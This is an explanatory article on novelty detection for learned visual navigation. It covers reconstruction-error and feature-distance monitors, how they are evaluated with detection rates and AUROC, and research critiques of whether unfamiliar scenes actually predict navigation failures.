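# Novelty detection for visual navigation: how a robot can tell that a scene is unfamiliar

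## Learned visual navigation and why unfamiliar scenes are a danger

Novelty detection for visual navigation is a safety technique for robots, drones and cars that steer by camera. These machines use a navigation network, a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, paths or collision predictions. A second program gives each image a novelty score, which should rise as the image becomes less like those the network learned from. If the score gets too high, the machine stops acting on the network's output and does something safer, such as slowing down or calling a person.

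An image is familiar if it resembles the training images and unfamiliar otherwise. Researchers usually call familiar images "in-distribution" and unfamiliar ones "out-of-distribution", though they disagree about how to define resemblance.

Novelty detection exists because navigation networks learn from examples. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. A training program adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs match the examples. No engineer specifies what the network should do in a scene that the examples leave out.

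### Two navigation networks

The simplest kind of learned visual navigation maps an image to a steering angle. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours of people driving, mostly in New Jersey, and paired each video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. They expressed steering as one divided by the turning radius, with zero for driving straight, negative values for left turns and positive values for right turns. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output for each frame and the driver's value. The trained network had about 250,000 weights and needed only one forward camera. On a typical drive near the company's New Jersey office, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

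The NVIDIA project shows how narrow the range of familiar scenes can be. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain almost no images of a car drifting out of it, and a network trained only on those recordings would slowly leave the road. The team had to create the missing images from side cameras and shifted views, and label each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

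Another design has the network predict the consequences of actions and leaves the choice of action to a planner. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to take a camera image and a sequence of planned actions and predict the probability of a collision during that sequence. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for a likely collision grows with the square of the speed. The robot carries out the first action, then plans again. The network learned from the robot's own experience, including low-speed collisions.

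Many current models extend the first design. They take a short sequence of recent images and a picture of the goal, output actions, and learn by imitating large sets of demonstrations, as *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) describes.

### Why the network answers anyway

Bojarski and colleagues also fed their steering network a picture of a forest with no road in it. The first two layers had picked out the road's edges in an image of an unpaved road, but they produced mostly noise for the forest. The network still outputs a turning radius in such cases, because it can compute one from any grid of pixels and has no output that means "no answer".

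The same problem is more dangerous in the collision predictor. Its final step, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so even a meaningless internal value looks like a probability. Kahn and colleagues warn that a plain predictor of this type may rate an unsafe place as safe when the place is completely new to it.

A network's output probabilities may not become less certain in unfamiliar surroundings. Networks that choose among several classes usually end in a softmax, which exponentiates the raw score of each class and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. People often read the largest result as the network's confidence, but the softmax only compares the classes with one another and does not compare the image with the training images.

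In fact confidence can rise with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every raw class score is a straight-line function of the input.
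2. Take almost any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. In that last region one class score grows faster than the others, barring exact ties. The gap between them widens without limit and the softmax output approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of 2 between the raw scores, the softmax gives the higher-scoring class 88%. If the gap doubles, it gives 98%, and if it doubles again, 99.97%. The stated confidence has gone up even though the input has moved further from everything in the training set.

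Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and a real image cannot be scaled up forever. They also scaled up random noise, forced it back into the valid pixel range, and found that ordinary classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

On more natural images, a classifier's confidence sometimes falls sharply when the image is unfamiliar, but not by enough to reliably separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the average confidence of a standard classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. It was 98% on new photographs of those objects, 84% on pictures of house numbers and 86% on noise. For a larger classifier, trained on the thousand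 categories of the ImageNet collection, average confidence fell from 80% on familiar images to between 36% and 48% on five unfamiliar collections. Even so, a confidence cut-off that accepts 95% of the familiar images would also accept between 53% and 72% of the unfamiliar ones.

Part of the problem is that two kinds of uncertainty get mixed together. The first is ambiguity in the data, as at a fork in the road, where left and right may be equally reasonable however much data the network was trained on. The second, model uncertainty, comes from having too little relevant training data, and it is the kind that matters in an unfamiliar place. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects researchers' warnings on this point, including that softmax outputs reliably capture only the first kind. Kahn and colleagues tried to estimate model uncertainty separately.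 They trained several networks on different random resamples of the data, randomly switched off parts of each network, and raised the collision estimate wherever the predictions varied widely.

All these confidence figures come from image classifiers, but they extend fairly naturally to a collision predictor, since the logistic function is a softmax with two classes. NVIDIA's steering network doesn't output a confidence figure that could be monitored.

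### How much unfamiliar scenes hurt

Ordinary test scores can hide the danger of unfamiliar scenes. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard benchmark for learned driving lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues retrained several driving models on a split that keeps training and test streets apart, then compared the old and new versions on the same 7,941 scenes. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point scale when they had not trained on the test streets, while a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower. For one model, the share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. These streets were only mildly unfamiliar, since they were in the same four cities as the training streets.

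Performance drops further in stranger scenes. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built pairs of simulated routes with the same location and traffic but one deliberate difference, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the ordinary routes. The worst case was a wall across the road, usually bearing a full-size picture of a road. On these routes, the four models examined closely, including one with a laser range sensor, went from near-perfect scores to zero. The researchers also list the lack of any fallback behaviour among the models' faults.

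That wall is also hard for novelty detection. A good picture of a road resembles the training images, so a novelty score based on appearance could well stay low when the robot faces it.

Robots can also navigate well in unfamiliar scenes. *VISTA* (2026) presents a navigation model that identified its goal correctly every time in outdoor, forest and office settings that were not in its training data, and passed 95% of its checkpoints on average. A monitor that stopped this robot whenever the scenery was new would have interrupted it often and prevented few failures. The main dispute about novelty detection is how often unfamiliarity and failure coincide.

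### One camera frame through the monitor

Suppose a robot is following a corridor when a door swings open just to its right. The monitoring loop handles the next camera frame as follows.

1. The image goes to the navigation network, which proposes an action.
2. A scoring program computes a novelty score for the same image.
3. The robot compares the score with a threshold, the highest score it will still treat as familiar.
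4. If the score passes the threshold, that event is an alarm. Some systems wait for a run of high scores first.
5. After an alarm, a fallback takes over from the proposed action.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) built a complete loop of this type on a four-legged robot. Its score measures how far the navigation network's internal summary of the image is from a standard pattern that training encourages. After an alarm, the program works out which third of the image contributed to the score. If it was the right third, the robot turns left. If it was the centre, the robot retraces its recent movements, and after too many failed attempts it stops and asks for help.

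Wang and colleagues trained the navigation network on 30 hours of recordings in which a person guided a robot along indoor and outdoor paths. The scoring method used only these recordings. The researchers set the threshold using a calibration set of familiar recordings kept out of training. The fallback was a short list of handwritten rules.

That list contains no examples of failure, which is typical. The walking robot in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) first crossed various kinds of ground under human control. Its designers cut out the image patches where its feet had landed safely, trained a detector on those alone, and used it to classify all later ground as known or unknown. This approach is useful because nobody can photograph in advance everything that might go wrong. However, such a detector picks up differences from its training data, and many of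 those differences are harmless.

A monitor must also be fast enough to raise an alarm before a collision. NVIDIA's system ran at 30 frames a second, so a monitor that checks every frame has about 33 milliseconds for each one. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as detecting, before a failure happens, that the whole decision system will perform poorly.

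### Feature vectors and autoencoders

Most scoring programs rely on one of two ways of boiling an image down.

As an image passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. Early lists reflect small details such as edges, while later ones reflect larger arrangements such as the outline of a road. A list from one of the later layers is called a feature vector. Two photographs of the same street, one taken at noon and one at dusk, differ in nearly every pixel but may still have similar feature vectors. Feature vectors therefore make it practical to measure how far a new image is from the training images, which Sinha and colleagues note is difficult with raw pixels. However, a network trained only to steer may discard the details that make a scene unfamiliar.

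An autoencoder is a separate network with two halves. The first compresses an image to a short code, and the second rebuilds the image from that code. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the autoencoder learns to rely on what its training images have in common. An autoencoder trained on thousands of corridor images rebuilds corridors well, but given a forest it will usually return a blurred or distorted picture. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, can serve as the novelty score.

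Richter and Roy (2017) introduced the modern form of the idea in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. They paired a navigation network with an autoencoder and had the robot switch to a cautious fallback whenever an image looked novel. They chose this approach partly because they doubted that uncertainty estimates from several networks, like those of Kahn and colleagues, would be accurate on inputs very different from the training data.

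### Measuring a monitor

At a given threshold, a monitor's detection rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that do. Some studies count dangerous and harmless cases instead of unfamiliar and familiar ones, which is usually a harder test.

Take some invented counts for a monitor that has scored 100 unfamiliar frames and 1,000 familiar ones:

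| Threshold | Alarms on 100 unfamiliar frames | Alarms on 1,000 familiar frames | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 200 | 95% | 20% |
| Middle | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% |
| High | 50 | 10 | 50% | 1% |

Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar frames but also raises more false alarms. To compare monitors without picking a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar frame scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Connecting the three points in the table to each other and to the plot's lower-left and upper-right corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94.

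A 5% false alarm rate would be hard to work with in practice, because at 30 frames a second it means 90 false alarms a minute on average. The rarer unfamiliar frames are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If only one frame in a thousand is truly unfamiliar, the middle threshold produces about 62 false alarms for every real detection.

A classifier's own confidence is a poor novelty score by the same measures. Hein and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier, trained on small photographs of objects, on pictures of house numbers and treated low confidence as the sign of novelty. The AUROC was 0.85, and the method detected about 22% of the house numbers at a false alarm rate of 5%.

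## What counts as an unfamiliar scene

Test frames must be labeled familiar or unfamiliar before anyone can measure detection and false alarm rates. This is easy when a robot trained in corridors sees a forest, but harder when it sees a corridor with new paint or a very clean glass door. Researchers also use the same terms to mean different things and, as Sinha and colleagues note, often don't state their definitions.

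### Five notions

The most literal notion is novelty of the image: the image is unlike the training images. The usual formal definition treats the training images as random draws from a probability distribution and counts a new image as novel if it came from a different distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this definition doesn't depend on the network, so the same new images are novel for any two networks trained on the same images.

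Researchers also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the image looks different but the correct answer stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In a semantic shift, the content is new and a classifier may have no correct label for it, as when a network that sorts cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane.

Model uncertainty is doubt about a model's prediction. It arises because many different settings of the weights may fit the training examples equally well but disagree about a new image. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018), which studies robots that move among pedestrians, proposes using this uncertainty to identify unseen data. However, it is an imperfect measure of novelty. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues,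 2018) gives the example of a vision system trained in cities. More city images will reduce its model uncertainty, but its predictions on country roads may still be overconfident or wrong.

An anomaly within a scene is an object or arrangement that does not belong there, such as a sofa on a motorway. The rest of the image can be ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an anomaly need not come from a new distribution, since it may be a rare draw from the old one.

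Engineers also write down the conditions a system is supposed to handle, which they call its operational design domain. The European aviation regulator's definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists these conditions for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and within set angles, the whole runway must be visible, and the weather must be clear. A computer can check the distance and angles from position sensors without using the image. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public collection used in the paper met the limits on position and angle. An image can therefore resemble the training data and still fall outside the design conditions.

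The fifth notion defines an unfamiliar scene as one where the navigation decision fails. Guérin and colleagues call an image "out-of-model-scope" if the network gets it wrong. The network's scope is the set of images it gets right, and a perfect monitor raises an alarm for every image outside it. The scope is specific to one network and changes when engineers retrain it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts this notion partly to avoid arguments about what counts as out-of-distribution. It also notes that networks usually get some of their own training images wrong.

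Navigation needs a looser definition, because several actions may be acceptable in the same place. A decision fails if acting on it leads to a collision, an unsafe stop or a wrong route.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the five notions to six cases, and some of its entries are judgement calls. "Should be" marks what a perfect estimate of model uncertainty would give. Real networks may give a different result, because they can make confident predictions in unfamiliar surroundings.

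| Case | Novel image | Model uncertainty | Anomaly in the scene | Outside design conditions | Decision fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A black ceiling, after training under white ones | Yes | Should be low | No | No | Probably not |
| The first traffic cone a robot meets | Yes, in a small area | Should be high | Yes | Usually not | Quite possibly |
| A closed glass door that looks like an open doorway | No | Low | No | Only if the designers excluded glass | Yes |
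| A blacked-out camera | Yes | Should be high | No | Yes | Very likely |
| Slowly thickening fog | Increasingly | Should rise | No | Yes, past a set limit | Eventually |
| Traffic lights carried on a truck | Barely | Often low | Yes | Usually not | Yes, if the car reacts to them |

No column matches the last one. Model uncertainty comes closest, but it misses the glass door and often the truck.

The examples of the ceiling and the cone come from McAllister and colleagues, who argue that an unfamiliar image is not in itself a sign of danger. Their experiments with changed textures support this. The ceiling fills much more of the picture than the cone, so a score that adds up differences over the whole image could easily be higher for the harmless change in the ceiling than for the cone, which is an obstacle.

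The glass door case is what Guérin and colleagues call an in-distribution error, in which the network is wrong about an image that resembles its training images. Better novelty detection won't help, because the image isn't novel.

A blacked-out camera is the easiest case for a monitor to detect, but it fits the definitions poorly. Guérin and colleagues class sensor failures as covariate shift, where the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. But a black frame doesn't show what the correct answer is, so the network could steer correctly only by luck.

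It is unclear how thick fog must be before a scene counts as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear point at which the images stopped being familiar. As an unambiguous rule, they suggest calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This suits fog fairly well, since foggy frames come in long runs. But the rule can't be applied to a single frame, and a robot can't measure its own accuracy on the road.

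*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a real incident in which a Tesla's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. A truck was carrying the lights, which were switched off. The paper calls such cases semantic anomalies, or odd combinations of individually familiar things. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses almost the same definition, and *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the truck as a test case.

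Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt the scene in a driving simulator and added billboards that showed stop signs. They set thresholds on two standard scores to give a 5% false-alarm rate on normal drives. A score based on the distance between feature vectors detected 47% of the trucks and 31% of the billboards, while a model-uncertainty score detected 63% of the trucks and 13% of the billboards. The counting was lenient, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. The 63% may also be partly an artifact of the simulation, since the car's object detector often failed to recognise the particular truck model.

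The same paper also tested a large language model that read a list of the objects in view, and it caught 84% of the trucks. Detecting an anomaly in the scene is a different task from detecting an error in the network, however. The language model caught only 9% of the object detector's ordinary mistakes, while the uncertainty score caught 80% at a very loose threshold.

### The argument for novelty detection

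The case for putting a novelty detector on a robot rests on three premises, which Richter and Roy state in compact form:

1. A navigation network's predictions on unfamiliar images cannot be trusted.
2. A program can recognise unfamiliar images.
3. There is a fallback that is safe in any scene.

From these they conclude that a robot can work "in arbitrary environments", whether or not its training covered them.

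The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true. They concern unfamiliar images, but the network stays in control when an image is familiar. The conclusion therefore also requires predictions on familiar images to be safe, and the glass door shows that they may not be.

### Whether unfamiliar means untrustworthy

*Monitizer* (2024), which presents software for building and comparing monitors, states the first premise, that if the input is out-of-distribution, the network's answer is unreliable however confident it is. The black ceiling is a counterexample if "unreliable" means "likely to be wrong", but the premise still holds if it means only that nobody has evidence for relying on the answer. Dario and colleagues defend novelty monitors on these precautionary grounds. They concede that such a monitor will reject many images on which the network does well, but think this acceptable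 because badly degraded images are rare.

Their own test with artificial fog shows the possible drawbacks of caution. The network had to draw a box around the runway, and they counted its answer as correct only if the box closely overlapped the true one. The novelty monitor measured four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. Without fog, the network was wrong on 20% of the images. The rejection rates below are derived from the published figures.

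| Fog | Network wrong | Share of wrong cases rejected | Share of right cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% |

The monitor reacted to the fog, but at each level of fog, its rejections were almost unrelated to whether the network was right. Rejecting images as a precaution made much more sense with heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images and the monitor rejected all of them.

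That monitor was crude, but a more sophisticated score can have the same problem. On normal drives, Elhafsi and colleagues' feature-distance score flagged 39% of the cases where the object detector made a mistake and 55% of those where it didn't, which is worse than guessing.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect novelty detector would catch the errors of an image-classifying network. They paired each of three familiar collections of labelled photographs with nine unfamiliar collections, some showing new kinds of object, some degraded and some deliberately altered to cause errors. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that always judged novelty correctly. Even with new kinds of object, which the network can't classify correctly, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.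 In the other tests it missed more, and many of the images it flagged were ones the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that a novelty detector can catch depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If half of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the network makes 2,500 errors on unfamiliar images and 250 on familiar ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 91% of all errors. If only 100 of the 10,000 are unfamiliar, the network makes 50 errors on unfamiliar images and 495 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches 9%. A robot that spends nearly all its time in familiar places is closer to the second case.

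A defender of novelty detection can reply that ordinary testing finds the errors on familiar images. Engineers can measure that 5% before they deploy the robot and decide whether it is acceptable. They can't measure the error rate in places they never thought of, and a novelty detector is meant to cover that gap. This seems right, but it only justifies using the detector as one safeguard among several, not relying on it to let the robot go anywhere.

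### Whether a program can recognise unfamiliar images

The second premise assumes that a boundary exists between familiar and unfamiliar scenes. Guérin and colleagues cite a result that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new images almost never lie between the training images, so even an ordinary test photograph requires some extrapolation. Strictly speaking, only the training images are indisputably familiar, and whether any other image counts as familiar depends on where someone chooses to set the boundary.

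Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores don't measure whether an image came from a different distribution, even when the line between familiar and unfamiliar scenes is clear. A score based on feature vectors measures whether the network's internal summary of an image is unusual, and a score based on output confidence measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes.

In one simple demonstration, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two had nearly the same feature vectors, and a distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A steering network that never learned to separate dry asphalt from ice could miss the ice in the same way.

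Bigger networks learn richer features, which help detect novelty up to a point. To estimate the limit, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on feature vectors from both familiar and unfamiliar images, training data that no real monitor would have in advance. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect on a hard set of images. Actual novelty scores did considerably worse, because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and make distance a less reliable measure of it. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of a distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the features that helped with one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others.

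Confidence has a different weakness in that it also drops for familiar but ambiguous images, like the fork in the road. Li and colleagues tested photographs that each showed several objects and so may have several correct labels. Confidence-based scores separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also examine the common repairs:

- Estimating model uncertainty. As training data accumulates, this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar images don't cease to exist. In their test, detection got worse with more data. They applied the estimate to a single linear layer, though, whose weights enough data will pin down. In a deep network, different weights can agree on every familiar image and disagree elsewhere, so the effect may well be weaker.
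- Adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
- Training the network to be unsure about a large set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of their tests, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
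- Estimating how probable each image is under the training distribution, and treating improbable images as unfamiliar.

The last repair has a mathematical problem. The odds that an image x is unfamiliar depend on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), and a model of the training images gives only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers is centred on 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left does better, with an AUROC of 0.92, because it treats larger numbers as more unfamiliar.

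This is a serious objection to novelty detection as a general theory, but less serious for a robot that mainly needs warning of gross changes. The four-property runway monitor rejected every image at the two stronger levels of defocus blur without a neural network. Li and colleagues grant that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests and that extensive pre-training generally helps. An autoencoder also does not inherit features learned only for steering. So premise 2 is plausible for blackouts, heavy noise and forests, but doubtful for anything that differs from the training images in one small but important respect. Inputs designed to deceive a network can also score as familiar.

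### Whether there is always a safe fallback

The third premise seems harmless for a corridor robot, which can usually just stop, but not for a drone, which can't hover forever. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor detects a problem, and that a drone landing with limited sensing might come down on a busy road.

Stopping can be the failure. In simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, misleading signs and lights made the car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway, so a monitor that detected the anomaly and then stopped the car would not have helped. When the camera is blacked out, any fallback that relies on the same camera also has no usable image.

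If a fallback only has to be safer than acting on the network's output in an unfamiliar scene, slowing down will often be enough. Meeting that standard can show that a robot is safer with a monitor than without one, depending on the false alarm rate, but it doesn't show that the robot can go anywhere.

Sinha and colleagues want engineers to judge the whole robot over time instead of one network on one image. If a drone fails to detect a strange bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, it crashes. A single missed detection may also be tolerable when ten in a row are not. They also see unfamiliarity as partly under the robot's control, because a drone that learned from slow, careful flights creates unfamiliar situations when it flies aggressively and can avoid many of them by slowing down.

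### What the critics would do instead

All three critiques object to the question novelty detection is meant to answer, but they propose different remedies. Guérin and colleagues would keep the existing methods but change the test, judging a monitor by the errors it catches. When they compared six methods under both the usual test and this one, the rankings differed, so the choice of test can affect which monitor to use. Li and colleagues accept detecting new distributions as a legitimate goal and want methods that directly estimate whether an input comes from one. They add that when the changes are mild, it is often better to have a network that still performs well than a monitor that raises an alarm. Sinha and colleagues would judge the whole robot instead of a single network.

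For a robot, failure is clearly the better target, but it is harder to measure than Guérin and colleagues suggest. Anyone can check a prediction about a labelled photograph against the label, but a navigation decision has no label, so somebody has to carry it out or simulate it to see what happens. These tests also miss the scenes that matter most, because nobody thought of including them.

Dario and colleagues run three monitors in sequence. The first checks the design conditions, the second checks the image for novelty, and the third checks the runway network's internal values for signs of failure. On 2,212 test images without added fog or noise, each monitor alone caught between 20% and 23% of the network's errors. The failure monitor needlessly rejected 8% of the images that the network got right, compared with 19% for the novelty monitor and 20% for the design-condition monitor. Under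 heavy noise, however, the failure monitor caught only 6% of the errors, while the novelty monitor caught them all. On the images without added fog or noise, the three together caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

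## Scoring a scene by how well a network can reconstruct it

Dario and colleagues tested a novelty monitor on runway images. It checked four properties that its designers had picked by hand. Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the novelty score removes the need to pick properties.

### Pomerleau's driving network

The idea predates modern deep learning. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, adds a reconstruction score to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a test vehicle using camera images. The network took in a coarse image of 30 rows by 32 columns, and its 30 output units represented steering directions. A much smaller layer of "hidden units" between the input and output held a compressed description of the road.

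Pomerleau gave the network a second set of outputs, one for each of the 960 input pixels. The network learned to steer as a person did and to reproduce the input image, using the same hidden units for both. Training took about three minutes and used several hundred images, recorded while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. Because it had so few hidden units, the network could encode only features that kept recurring in those images, such as the road's edges and lane markings. It would therefore incorrectly reconstruct a road with a different number of lanes.

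The score is the correlation between the input image I and the rebuilt image R:

ρ(I, R) = [mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)] / (σ_I × σ_R)

Here mean(I × R) is the average of the pixel-by-pixel products, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of the pixel values in each image. A ρ of 1 means the two images have the same pattern of light and dark, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated. Pomerleau defined the reconstruction error as 1 − ρ.

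Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, which can differ between an image and its rebuilt version even on a familiar road. For example, if the network rebuilds the four-pixel image (0, 0, 1, 1) as (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), the contrast is lower but the edge is in the right place, and the correlation is exactly 1. If it returns (0, 1, 1, 0), which has the right contrast but the wrong pattern, the correlation is 0.

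In the main test, the vehicle drove a quarter of a mile along a single-lane path that became a two-lane street. Pomerleau measured the steering error at each point as the difference in curvature between the network's turn and a person's. Steering error and reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 along the route. The network steered accurately and reconstructed the image accurately on a typical image of the single-lane path, but did both badly at a fork and on the two-lane street.

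This is stronger evidence than a test on images labelled familiar or unfamiliar, because it compares the score with the network's actual mistakes. However, it comes from one short drive, and both errors rose when the road changed, so that single change may account for much of the 0.92. The figure doesn't show that the score could pick out the network's mistakes on familiar road.

The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was more accurate. If a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in the error indicated that the vehicle had reached it. The system could also run several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steer with whichever reconstructed the current image best. In this way the vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour. Each network's error is also informative without comparison to the others, so a high error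 from all of them would show that none was suited to the road.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (2025) uses nearly the same scheme for agents that learn by trial and error. Each known environment has its own autoencoder, threshold and control policy, and the agent uses the policy for the environment whose autoencoder gives the lowest reconstruction error. If every error is above its threshold, the program treats the environment as new and trains another autoencoder and policy for it.

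Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. The hidden units had to encode everything in the picture, including details irrelevant to steering, which could harm the steering. He had not seen this happen, but suggested using separate hidden units for the reconstruction if it ever did. It was an open question whether the reconstruction error would then still predict steering mistakes.

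### A separate autoencoder

Richter and Roy separated the two tasks completely. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, describe the robot as a model race car that learned to drive through a hallway with a collision-avoidance network. The method works as follows:

1. Train the navigation network on a set of images.
2. Train the autoencoder to rebuild the same images.
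3. Compute the reconstruction error of every training image and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these errors.
4. On the road, compute the error of each new image. If it is above the threshold, ignore the navigation network and return to a safe prior behaviour.
5. Collect data in the unfamiliar place and use it for further training.

The error is the mean squared error. For an image x with K pixels and its rebuilt version y,

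MSE(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ (x_k − y_k)²

where the sum runs over all the pixels. With 10,000 training images, the threshold is the error that only 100 of them exceed. An older approach based the threshold on the largest error of any training image, which a single odd image can push up.

In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than a safe baseline policy. The gain comes from the navigation network, so it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar scenes the autoencoder detected. A false alarm should mainly slow the robot down, because it can keep driving and collecting data under the prior behaviour.

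This design grew out of earlier work on planning from maps. A planner by Richter and Vega-Brown was 80% faster in familiar environments than one required to guarantee safety, and reached more than 8 metres a second in cluttered, unmapped indoor spaces. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning* (2017), explains that such a planner predicts the probability of a collision in places the robot can't yet see. Its Bayesian method combines training data with a cautious prior estimate, and automatically relies on the prior when there is little relevant data.

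Richter then moved to raw camera images because they contain useful information from well beyond the range where a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. But ordinary neural networks lack this automatic caution, so the robot needed a separate novelty signal.

In the thesis, the robot also labels its own training data, so it can start with no training. At first, every place is presumably unfamiliar and the robot drives cautiously. As it gathers labelled images and retrains, more types of environment become familiar and it can drive faster in them.

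According to Chen and colleagues, the original paper acknowledges that the test environment was highly structured and that a pixel-by-pixel score would not work well if the training images varied more, as they do in real driving. When familiar and unfamiliar images look very different, their reconstruction errors hardly overlap, so the exact threshold matters little.

A test on handwriting shows how much depends on that condition. Richter and Roy trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found that it could identify letters in unusual fonts as novel. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021), Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang repeated the test with 100 digits and 100 letters, and the autoencoder sorted them all correctly. When they trained a new autoencoder without the digits 2, 3 and 5, it accepted 83 of 100 images of those digits as familiar.

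A classifier trained on the same seven digits had the opposite weakness. When the researchers treated a top probability below 99% as a sign of novelty, it detected 86% of the unseen digits but only 31% of the letters.

### Why an autoencoder can rebuild an unfamiliar image

Training lowers the autoencoder's error on familiar images but does not directly constrain its error on other images. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), a particle physics paper, describes the property a novelty score needs. The error should rise as inputs become less probable under the training distribution, but ordinary training does not ensure that it does.

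The problem appears even with a two-pixel camera. Suppose both pixels always have the same value in the training images, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that the images lie on the line y = x. An autoencoder with a one-number code learns to encode each image as the average of its two pixels and to rebuild it by writing that average twice.

| Image | Code | Rebuilt image | Mean squared error | Distance to nearest training image |
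|---|---|---|---|---|
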